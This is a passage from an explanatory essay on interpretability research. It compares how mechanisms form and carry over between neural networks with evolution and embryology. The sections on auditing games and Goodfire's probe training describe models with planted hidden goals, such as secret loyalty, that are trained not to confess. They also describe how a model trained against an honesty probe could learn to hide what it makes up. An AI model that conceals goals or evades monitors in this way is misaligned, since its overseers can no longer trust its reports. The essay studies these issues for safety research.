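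Researchers can also mistake a limitation of their tools for a difference between networks. Earlier analyses of networks that multiply modulo a prime found that they used nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that this was an artefact of arranging the numbers in their usual order. Multiplication has its own natural order. Modulo 7, for example, the numbers can be arranged as successive powers of 3, which gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Counting from zero, 2 is at position 2 and 6 is at position 3. These positions add up to 5, which is the position of their product, because 2 × 6 = 12 leaves a remainder of 5 on division by 7 and 5 is at position 5. When the researchers arranged the network's numbers by powers in this way, a few frequencies were enough and its neurons fell into clear groups.

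This is also a simple case of training data shaping a mechanism. If the training data gives the products of pairs of numbers instead of their sums, a network arranges the numbers differently around the circle, although it still adds positions. But this changes the task, so it doesn't show what a subtler change, such as a different mixture of texts, would do to a language model's circuits.

### Fifty runs of a language model

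Language models are much harder to rerun, and researchers have mostly compared what the resulting models can do. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) retrained five of the Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million weights, nine more times each, for a total of fifty runs including the originals. Each new run used the same settings and text, but different starting weights and a different arrangement of the text into batches. Because both changed at once, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

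Runs of the same size reached similar accuracy on standard tests, except for two runs of the 410-million-weight model, in which training error spiked and performance suddenly dropped. Most runs also went through the phases of learning at similar times.

Individual answers were less stable. To compare runs, the team used Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

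Between runs, κ settled at about 0.5. If two runs would agree by chance on 25% of questions, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. They could have the same accuracy and still give different answers to more than a third of the questions. Some of this disagreement probably comes from guessing, since models this small do not know many of the answers. A study of why one Pythia model gave a particular answer may be explaining an answer that another seed would have changed.

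Van der Wal and colleagues did not compare circuits between seeds, but they cite earlier work in which various circuit components emerged in Pythia models of different sizes after 2 to 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments), within the first few per cent of training. These components include name-mover heads, which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2. This is some evidence that similar components form at similar times, though they need not fit together in the same way.

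The team also tried to predict which runs would go wrong. They summarised each checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, with a few statistics and sorted the checkpoints into five states. The two unstable runs departed from the usual sequence of states long before their test scores fell. Sequences based on most of the smaller models also predicted how well the 410-million-weight runs would perform (R² above 0.9). But there were only ten such runs, two of them extreme, which makes a high R² easier to get. The predictions also became reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when stopping a bad run would save little computing.

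### What the update rule leaves out

Researchers know the rule that changes a network's weights, but the rule contains no terms for circles, frequencies or names, and by itself it explains little about what a network learns. The adding network has more than 200,000 weights and was trained for 40,000 steps, so a complete record of its weights would contain about nine billion numbers. Anyone with the code can reproduce that record, but before Nanda and colleagues analysed the network, researchers could have learned from it only that accuracy jumped after about 10,000 steps.

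Evolutionary biologists are in a similar position. They know that mutation supplies variation and that selection favours whatever reproduces best, but nobody could have predicted from this that one of twelve flasks would contain citrate users. The replays showed that the outcome depended on something that had happened by generation 20,000. Researchers then had to study the bacteria's genes and growth to find out what it was.

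Knowing the training procedure is still very useful once researchers have identified a mechanism to study. It let Nanda and colleagues remove weight decay and see whether grokking still occurred, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation between shrinking weights and rising accuracy. But their progress measures relied on the frequencies of the finished network, so they could calculate the measures only after training. They acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when a jump would occur, and that the analysis took a great deal of manual work on one simple task.

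### Runs that nobody repeats

Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of the compute required. Training compute grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so one more run of the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion weights, would take about as much compute as 29 runs at 410 million. They mention another group that trained ten language models with 7 billion weights from different seeds but has not released the checkpoints. Frontier models are far more expensive to train, and a company has little commercial reason to train a second one just to check whether the same circuits form.

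Outsiders would also lack the training data and the details of the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This stage is harder to replay even in principle because the model trains on its own answers, so a small early difference between two runs changes what each learns from later. Similarly, the by-products of Lenski's citrate users accumulated in the flask and changed the conditions for their descendants.

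Fully open models are the exception. EleutherAI released Pythia's data, weights and checkpoints, and the Allen Institute for AI has done the same for its newer OLMo series. Researchers who want to know how a mechanism formed have good reason to work on these models, even though they are less capable than the best closed ones.

### Lessons from evolution and embryos

Biologists have learned to expect evolution to repeat itself more in overall performance than in the underlying genes. Selection acts on how well a cell grows, and many different mutations can have the same effect on growth. Likewise, the training objective scores only a network's outputs, and many settings of the weights produce the same outputs. The biological lesson passes Hesse's test because networks share the property behind it, and the adding networks are an example of the lesson.

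The explanation for why citrate use evolved late applies less well to neural networks, because it depends on competition between lineages. A rare variant can disappear from a flask before it has time to improve, but an ordinary training run has no population of rival networks. The training rule also adjusts all the weights together and doesn't depend on a lucky mutation. Memorisation and the circular mechanism do compete in a sense, but within one network, where both can exist at once and weight decay gradually shifts the balance between them.

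Comparisons with embryos are also popular. *Interpretability through two lenses*, a forum post by a writer who favours the approach of physics, mentions a paper on the "embryology" of a language model. Embryos of one species turn out alike largely because they inherit a genome that selection has tested over many generations. A network trained from scratch starts with random numbers and gets nearly everything specific from its data during a single run. Interpretability researchers therefore need to train networks from several seeds before treating one as typical, whereas embryologists can rely on a single healthy specimen.

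The post also cites a study in which many deep networks followed paths on the same low-dimensional manifold during training, meaning that their paths varied in only a few independent ways. If so, one run may be a good guide to the general course of others, though details such as which frequencies a network uses could still differ.

Embryologists study how a structure forms in order to understand the finished one. This approach has worked well for the adding network, and researchers could use the replay experiment almost unchanged. They could restart a language model's training from successive checkpoints, reshuffle the remaining text each time, and find the point after which a given circuit always forms. Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints, whereas Blount and colleagues had clones from 16 dates. If most circuits emerge within the first 10 billion tokens, each replay would need about 3% of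 a full training run.

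## Human-made objects: models built to be understood

The makers of a neural network can change it to make it easier to explain. They can train it under rules that keep its mechanisms simple, give it a mechanism or goal they already know, or use what they find inside it to control what it learns next. Biologists can restart evolution from a frozen sample, but they still have to explain whatever evolves. The closest they have come to making an organism easier to explain is a bacterium with 473 genes.

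### The minimal cell

In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (2016), Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues set out to make a cell so simple that they could work out what every gene in it does. They started from a synthetic copy of the *Mycoplasma mycoides* genome, which had 901 genes. For their first design, they used the biochemical literature and limited experiments with transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves into a genome and disrupt the genes they land in, to choose 440 genes that seemed dispensable. They built the genome without these genes in eight segments and tested each one in a cell that kept the other seven-eighths of the original genome. Only one segment gave living colonies, and these grew poorly.

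Experiments with many more insertions showed what had gone wrong. Of the 901 genes, 240 were essential, 432 were not, and 229 were "quasi-essential" (a cell can survive without them but grows less well). Two genes can also do the same essential job, so neither looks essential when researchers disrupt one at a time, and backup heads in GPT-2 cause the same problem.

Three more rounds of design and testing produced JCVI-syn3.0, which has a smaller genome than any cell in nature that can reproduce by itself. Its population doubles in about three hours, compared with one hour for the wild bacterium. Hutchison and colleagues did not know the functions of 149 of its 473 genes, almost a third.

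Biologists have since reduced that number, but slowly. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, estimate that the functions of about 15% of the genes are still unknown. They took 56 proteins that had no informative description and compared their sequences and predicted shapes with those of known proteins. They found similarities for 16 and none for the other 40. These 16 matches are computational predictions that experiments have yet to confirm.

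Several of the 16 resemble toxins or immune defences, which should be of little use to a bacterium with rich food and no parasites. Mushegian and colleagues suggest that disrupting some of these genes may be harmful only because it disturbs neighbouring genes, although this would not explain all of them.

The minimal cell shows that removing parts can make a system smaller without making the rest easy to understand. ARC found something similar with its 432-weight network. But Hutchison and colleagues could only delete genes from an organism that evolution had already organised. They could not rerun its evolution with each protein limited to interacting with a few others, whereas researchers can impose a comparable limit on a network during training.

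### Networks with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about one activation in four to be nonzero. Because so few weights are nonzero, each neuron has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

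The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text in code with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance when they held everything outside it at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense (ordinary) model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

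The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two signals, one positive for any quotation mark and the other positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it to determine the closing mark. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network, so this explanation covers only part of what those components do.

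In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao compares circuits like this, which have about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, to the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found for identifying indirect objects. Those heads have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because his team built new models, whereas Wang and colleagues explained an existing one.

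A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far, which amounts to

signal = opening brackets / tokens

Another head checks whether the signal is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1, so the model closes one bracket. A nested list with two in 10 tokens gives 0.2, so it closes two. But if the nested list runs to 40 tokens, the signal falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one. A stray bracket in a comment before a flat list can cause the opposite error, since two opening brackets in 12 tokens give 0.17.

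Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them in the model. This is better evidence than a high faithfulness score because the predictions were about inputs unlike those in the original task.

Sparse models have simpler circuits but need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Allowing fewer nonzero weights makes circuits simpler but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both simplicity and capability, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team does not expect to train interpretable frontier models this way, but hopes to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in frontier models.

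### Do the simple models resemble ordinary ones?

That plan depends on sparse and dense models working in similar ways. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind holds projects on toy models, tiny language models and specially constructed models to a higher standard than other work, because it is easy to end up studying quirks that will not generalise. A rule that changes nearly every weight could introduce such quirks.

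There is some evidence that dense models resemble the sparse one. Like the sparse model, dense models of similar ability fail on long nested lists, and Gao and colleagues discovered this only because they understood the sparse circuit. The dense models may have a similar mechanism, but different mechanisms can produce the same mistake.

The team also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, connected by "bridges" that translate activations from one model to the other at each layer. They changed a sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to end the text with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The bridges evidently translate something the dense model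 can use, but the work on GPT-2 showed that controlling a behaviour is weak evidence about how a network normally produces it.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines whether researchers can explain single weights without first choosing a task. It reports that they can for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, a far larger fraction than in dense ones. Counting only nonzero weights matters because, if 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, someone could claim to have explained 99.9% of the network without understanding any of its behaviour. The result makes sparse models more useful for developing methods, but it suggests that those methods won't work on a dense model without a way to translate that model into a simpler form.

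### Models with a known secret

Even in a sparse model, nobody knows the mechanism in advance, so researchers have nothing to check an explanation against. Jonas and Kording could check theirs because engineers had designed the chip. Researchers can do the same with a compiled transformer, whose weights come from a human-written program instead of from training. For the brackets, the program might mark each opening bracket and average the marks, and the compiler would set the weights of one attention head to do that. If an interpretability method finds a different mechanism, the method is wrong.

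A method that works on a compiled model may still fail on a trained one, because a person is likely to write a tidier program than training produces. For example, ARC's hand-built network did not match its trained network neuron for neuron.

Researchers can make a more realistic test by training a secret into an ordinary model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it. They called this an auditing game. One such model is not enough to compare methods, because a method might happen to suit that secret.

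Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and planted each behaviour in two ways:

- In one version, they trained the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour.
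- In the other, they trained it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

The models often confessed to their planted behaviours when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confessions give 56 models.

The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and usually had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write many opening passages, which the target then continued as plain text, without the usual conversation format. The tool doesn't need access to the target's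 activations.

Tools that use the activations helped less. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the text-completion tool reached 86.6%. On models trained on conversations, the five tools made almost no difference. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of models. Adding a direction meant to make the target more honest lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

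These results suggest that access to a model's internals isn't always the best way to find a hidden goal, but they don't show that the internals lack the necessary information. Some tools produced good evidence, but the agent ignored it, confused it with noise or failed to turn it into a correct guess. A person might make better use of the same evidence. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, so an investigator doesn't need to look inside the model to find them.

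The large difference between models trained on documents and those trained on conversations is a problem for any test that uses a planted secret. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple interpretability techniques revealed the training material of some models trained on documents. A tool that succeeds on such a model may be detecting traces of how researchers planted the behaviour, and a goal that arose in ordinary training might not leave those traces. Using several training methods reduces this risk, but cannot show which, if any, resembles how a model would acquire a dangerous goal by accident.

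Researchers also know less about a planted secret than about a compiled program, because they know the behaviour they trained for but not how the weights produce it. An auditing game can therefore show whether an investigator found the right goal, but not whether an explanation of the mechanism behind that goal is right.

### Choosing what a network learns

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes using interpretability during training, instead of waiting until training ends to find out what a model has learned. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, calls this intentional design and compares it to moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering. A breeder who selects for one trait often gets others with it. Similarly, a model trained on mathematics explained in pirate slang will learn both.

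Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to estimate how a training example would change each feature. For a feature with direction d and strength f, the estimate is

effect = average over the text of f × (d · g)

where g is the gradient of the training objective with respect to the activations. If the features have accurate labels, a person or another model can read the list and decide to keep the mathematics and reject the slang.

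Goodfire warns that removing the part of the gradient along the pirate direction, the obvious way to reject pirate slang, fails because the data still favour the slang and the model learns another way to produce it. For example, if the pirate direction is d = (1, 0) and the gradient is g = (3, 4), the removal leaves (0, 4). If the model can also produce the slang along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the remaining gradient still pushes it that way by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Goodfire reports better results with methods that don't work directly against the training signal, but so far these mostly handle relatively simple behaviours.

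A harder problem is that an internal signal may stop being informative once researchers train against it. Suppose a probe detects from a model's activations when the model is making something up, and training penalises the model whenever the probe fires. The model can lower the penalty by making up less, or by representing what it makes up in a form the probe misses. If the probe then didn't fire, that would be poor evidence of honesty. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that any such signal gives the model an incentive to hide what the signal measures, though the effect should be slower if researchers only use the signal to choose between versions of a model.

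In response, Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the probe's output as the reward for reinforcement learning. The trained model could no longer fool the probe directly by changing its own activations, because the probe read only the copy's. According to Goodfire, the trained model made up less, the method held up over billions of tokens, and the probe still worked on the trained model. This is encouraging, but the trained model could still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy does not recognise as false. People can often catch false statements by checking them against other sources, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a model had stopped deceiving them or had only become better at it.

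Goodfire also suggests using some interpretability tools for training and reserving others for testing. Tools used in training have to use little compute because they run constantly, while a final test can be slow and thorough. But the split protects the test only if the two sets of tools fail in different ways. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools share assumptions about how networks represent things, so a change that makes one tool miss a behaviour may make others miss it too. It describes all the proposed solutions as hypothetical until someone tests them extensively.

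Steering is also a practical test of interpretability, since researchers can see whether a tool helped them get the model they wanted. As with the bridges, though, success would be only limited evidence that anyone understands the model.

### Networks as laboratory animals

Even these methods leave most of the mechanism to training. Gao and colleagues chose how many weights could be nonzero, but training produced the flawed method of counting brackets. Goodfire likewise wants only to guide what networks learn, not to write them by hand.

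Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, applies this point to neuroscience. Neuroscientists often use language models as computational models of the brain. A traditional computational model contains the mechanisms that researchers want to test, whereas a language model contains mechanisms that nobody chose and few people understand. Toneva therefore thinks neuroscientists should treat a language model like a mouse or a fruit fly, an organism they have to study before they can learn anything about people from it. In this case, neuroscientists borrow from interpretability research, because they need its tools to study the model.

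In her main example, models trained only on written text can predict activity in parts of the brain that process the sounds of speech. Words with more letters usually have more sounds, so information about word length can help predict this activity. When Toneva's group located and disrupted a language model's representation of word length, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. The original match was real, but the model and the brain were responding to different properties that tend to occur together.

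Neuroscientists who use a language model as a model organism can also change it in a way they cannot change a mouse. In "brain-tuning", they train the model further on brain recordings from people listening to stories or watching films, so that its internal representations become more like the brain's. Toneva reports that tuned models can predict brain activity for new people and new stories, and that these predictions rely on more than word length.

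Success on new stories does not rule out the original mistake, because long words have more sounds in almost any story. Experiments that remove a suspected shortcut are better evidence, but researchers have to suspect it first. Toneva's group caught the problem with word length because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. She warns that similar correlations could easily mislead researchers in parts of the brain they know less about.

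## Replaced within months: which findings carry over

Toneva compares language models to mice and fruit flies, but biologists have worked on those species for more than a century. Researchers published papers in 2008, 2018 and 2025 on how one population of Lenski's bacteria came to eat citrate, and they could return to the question because his laboratory had kept the bacteria frozen. A better model usually appears within months of someone explaining how a frontier model (one of the most capable available) does something, and the new model may do it differently.

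### The pace of replacement

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which covers Epoch AI's July 2026 analysis of these leads, the top model had changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

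A new model can take the lead without being clearly better than the one it replaces. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks later. Epoch scores them at 157.9 and 161.3, but its uncertainty ranges overlap, at 155.4 to 165.5 and 158.4 to 170.3. A new version number also doesn't show that the company started again from random weights, since it may have trained an existing network further. Open-weight models change about as quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.1 in April and GLM-5.2 in June.

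OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements, OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex on 14 October, less than six months later. GPT-5.1 had lasted just under four months in ChatGPT. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) gives 23 December as GPT-5.6's retirement date and quotes OpenAI's explanation that retiring models two generations back frees computing power for newer ones.

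Models last longer in the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send them requests. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 has no shutdown date there yet. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5, released in August 2025, to shut down after 16 months, along with any versions that customers had trained further.

Two of the Claude models that Anthropic's researchers have studied most closely are no longer available through its API. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 19 February 2026 as the retirement date for Claude 3.5 Haiku, eleven months after Lindsey and colleagues published their study of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main subject of the workspace experiments, was retired on 30 November, the same year the paper was published. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the drawbacks of retiring models. Outsiders never had either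 model's weights, but they could ask Haiku about Dallas and check that it answered Austin. They can no longer do even that, because requests to retired models fail.

### Specimens that do not age

Retirement doesn't destroy a network, however. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and hopes to make old models available again at some point. Its own researchers could therefore repeat the Dallas experiment in ten years and get the same result, apart from rounding differences. Few laboratory animals can be preserved this way, since researchers have to regrow even a frozen strain before studying it, and each new brain is different.

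InceptionV1 shows how much researchers can gain by sharing one set of weights. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah describes thousands of "footholds" in the network, neurons that he and his colleagues understand fairly well and whose connections they know. When a colleague at another institution posted an image made with the network, Olah could tell by eye which neurons the colleague had used. GPT-2 small has played a similar role for language. Wang and colleagues published their circuit for indirect objects in 2022, three years after the model's release, and researchers were still testing methods on the sentences from that study in 2026.

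Studying an old network for its own sake is reasonable if people still rely on it or if it is a good place to develop methods. But hardly anyone needs to know how GPT-2 picks a name. Such findings are valuable mostly if they help us understand other networks, including ones that don't exist yet.

### Facts, regularities and methods

Some results of the Dallas experiment are more likely than others to carry over to new models. Features for Texas helped Haiku arrive at Austin, which will always be true of Haiku but may be false of every other model. The experiment also suggests that language models often work out an unstated intermediate step before answering, but evidence from one model cannot establish this in general. Even if none of these findings carry over, researchers can still use the same technique on the next model to trace which features drive which others.

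Some results from probing have lasted longer than others. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how researchers used probes from 2016 to 2019 to look for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length, producing a "rich catalogue" of what particular networks' activations contained. Those networks are now mostly of historical interest, but the method is still in use. In 2026, Goodfire used a probe to make a language model make up less information. A warning from that period also still applies, that finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it. The lens readings for "Spanish" in Sonnet 4.5 are a recent example.

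Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders back even further, to work on sparse coding from the 1990s. The method keeps working on new networks because it doesn't depend on what the directions in their activations represent.

Some regularities have also lasted. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of polysemantic neurons in image classifiers from 2015 onwards, and in animal brains from 2007. Lindsey and colleagues still had to deal with them in a language model in 2025. Sharkey and colleagues describe attention heads as polysemantic too. The finding is very general, and its main use is to warn researchers against interpreting a network one part at a time.

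### Matching neurons between networks

Unit 447 in layer 4c detects cars only in what Olah calls the "canonical" InceptionV1, meaning one particular set of weights. If someone trains the same architecture again, the number 447 carries no information. A layer's contribution to the next one is a sum over its neurons,

y = v₁ ReLU(w₁·x) + v₂ ReLU(w₂·x) + … + vₙ ReLU(wₙ·x)

where w holds a neuron's incoming weights and v its outgoing ones. The terms of a sum can come in any order, so training has no reason to put the car detector in the same place twice.

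Researchers therefore match neurons by their activations. They run both networks on the same inputs and, for each neuron in one, look for the neuron in the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly. Two copies of GPT-2 small, with 36,864 such neurons each, form about 1.36 billion pairs. If one unrelated pair in a million looked similar by chance, there would be about 1,360 false matches, the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the dead salmon study.

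According to *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), early studies found little direct matching between neurons in different networks. Gurnee and colleagues then showed in 2024 that independently trained GPT-2 models share some neurons with consistent, interpretable meanings, which they called universal neurons. Both results can be true, because a minority of neurons can match well even when most don't. A researcher who finds an interesting neuron in one network therefore can't assume that other networks have a matching one.

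If neurons are polysemantic, comparing features should work better than comparing neurons, because two networks might represent the same properties but distribute them over their neurons differently. Lan and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on different models and found significant alignment between their features. A significant match can still be far from complete, though, and the autoencoders themselves add some disagreement. Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds among their known failings. Suppose 50% of the features from model A have a close match in model B, but two autoencoders trained on model A match each other on only 60% of their features. Most of the mismatch between the models would then come from the autoencoders, and the models could be much more alike than one would infer from the 50% match.

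There is also more informal evidence that the same features recur. Barez and colleagues mention studies from 2015 and 2016 that found neurons for quotation marks, line lengths and brackets in recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time. About ten years later, Gao and colleagues found circuits for quotation marks and brackets in small transformers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracks line length. Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that early layers of image networks detect edges, as InceptionV1's do.

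These examples probably overstate the similarity, since people were more likely to look for and notice familiar properties. But they are still hard to explain as coincidence. For example, text contains brackets that need closing, so keeping track of them is useful to any network that predicts text well.

Different networks can keep track of open brackets in different ways. A recurrent network can add one to a running count when a bracket opens and subtract one when it closes. Gao's transformer averages its bracket signal over all the text so far, which is why it fails on long nested lists. Someone who knew only that both networks represent brackets could not have predicted this failure.

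### Similar shapes, different directions

Many findings about language models concern directions in the activations rather than single neurons, and these have even less reason to stay in place. Suppose a layer passes on the activations h and the next layer multiplies them by weights W. Now rotate all the activations with a matrix R, and rotate the weights to compensate:

(W Rᵀ)(R h) = W h

The result is the same because RᵀR is the identity. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with different directions for "spider". Some parts of a real transformer favour particular directions, which limits this freedom, but the training objective doesn't tie a concept to any one direction.

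Relations between concepts can carry over even when the numbers representing them change. Suppose one model represents "dog" as (1, 0) and "wolf" as (0.8, 0.6), and another represents them as (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The second pair is the first rotated by 90 degrees. In both models, the similarity between the two concepts, which is the sum of the products of their coordinates, is 0.8. The models are identical under a measure of similarity that ignores rotation, but show no resemblance under one that compares them number by number. This is one reason Simon and colleagues are cautious about such comparisons.

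Barez and colleagues group universality with the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that capable networks converge on a common representation of the world, and call both hypotheses. Even if the strongest version were true and every frontier model had the same geometry, a probe built for one model could still fail on the next. In the example, a probe that detects dogs and wolves by checking whether the first number is above 0.5 works perfectly in the first model and misses both animals in the second. To move the probe, researchers would have to run many inputs through both models and work out the rotation. Gao and colleagues trained their bridges to do a more complicated version of this. The process requires access to both models, and someone would still have to check that the translated probe works.

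### Circuits in larger and newer models

Circuits combine several parts, so they can differ between models in more ways than a single part can, even if the models share many of the parts. For example, name-mover heads appear in both GPT-2 and Pythia models.

Induction heads are probably the best-known general finding about circuits. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the score of whatever came after it. After reading "Mrs Dalloway" once, a model with these heads will expect "Dalloway" the next time it reads "Mrs". Olsson and colleagues described induction heads in 2022, and Barez and colleagues use them as a case study in three chapters of their 2026 survey. They are useful in almost any text, which may be why so many models have them. The 26 heads for indirect objects serve a much narrower purpose, and a larger model might identify indirect objects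 as part of some broader ability.

When Nanda and his colleagues took the workspace experiments from Claude to Qwen, they could use the same method, the J-lens, but only some of the results reappeared.

### Using old tools on a model's relatives

Sparse autoencoders for large models are expensive to train, so researchers would like to reuse them. Google DeepMind has published a large set called Gemma Scope for its open-weight Gemma models. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tests these autoencoders on pruned versions of the models, in which some of the weights have become zero. The measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

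FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and always outputting x̄ scores 1.

One of the two pruning methods, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights. The other, Wanda, also considers the size of the activations each weight multiplies, so it keeps small weights that make a large difference.

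| Model | Pruning | Weights removed | FVU | Features active on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0% | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda | 50% | 0.024 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude | 50% | 0.077 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0% | 0.267 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda | 30% | 0.283 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude | 30% | 0.369 | 52.9 |

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* reports that after Wanda pruning removed half of Gemma 3's weights, an autoencoder could still explain 97.6% of the variance. The paper calls this remarkable, and it is striking, but the unexplained share more than doubled. After magnitude pruning, that share was seven times its original size, and more than half of the features normally active on an input were inactive. The method used to change a model therefore matters as well as the size of the change.

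*DLM-Scope* (2026) looks at a more common kind of change. It studies Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The model has a base version and a version trained further to follow instructions. The researchers trained one set of autoencoders on each version. They then tested each set in the instruction-tuned model by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions and measuring how much worse it became at filling in masked words. The two sets performed almost equally well in five of the tested layers, from near the input to well into the second half of the network. The base model's autoencoders did clearly worse only in the deepest layer. That layer is closest to the output, so it is plausible that training on a new style of answer would change it most.

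This helps researchers who can't afford to train new autoencoders for every variant of a model, but it is weaker evidence that the features keep their meanings. An autoencoder can reproduce activations well and still miss the features that matter, as Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial data. Reuse is riskiest when researchers want to know what further training has added. If fine-tuning gave a model a hidden loyalty, an autoencoder trained on the base version might have no feature for it, and its average reconstruction error would barely change because the loyalty rarely affects the text the model writes.

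Both studies also tested closely related models. A pruned model keeps many of its parent's weights, and an instruction-tuned model starts from all of them. A successor trained from scratch shares none, and its activations may have a different length, in which case the old autoencoder cannot process them. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 each have their own official autoencoders. People also have to label the new features or pay for another model to do it, although they can reuse the training code and what they learned about choosing settings.

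### When models began to reason in writing

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, arrived with OpenAI's o1-preview in autumn 2024. Anthropic released its first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. A month later, Lindsey and colleagues published their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model.

The earlier findings remain true after the change. A reasoning model still computes one token at a time by passing activations through its layers, and the same weights can often run with or without reasoning. Epoch's table, for example, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 both without reasoning and with up to 32,000 tokens of it. But the findings now explain less of how a model reaches its answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku computed the next token. A model that writes 32,000 tokens repeats that step 32,000 times, and each result depends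 on the tokens before it. Barez and colleagues worry that, as models grow, "reasoning emerges that we cannot yet trace".

In the workspace experiments, Sonnet 4.5 depended less on its lens directions for arithmetic when it could write out its steps. A circuit that holds an intermediate result internally may still exist in a reasoning model but no longer be what matters for the answer.

Reasoning models affected some methods more than others. Probes and ablations work on any token, so researchers can apply them at each step of the reasoning. A method that explains one choice at a time also needs a way to choose which of the thousands of choices to explain. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning, usually starts from an existing model, so tools built for the original might still work. The results on Dream-7B support this only weakly, because instruction tuning is typically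 a much smaller change than reinforcement learning.

### Common descent and convergence

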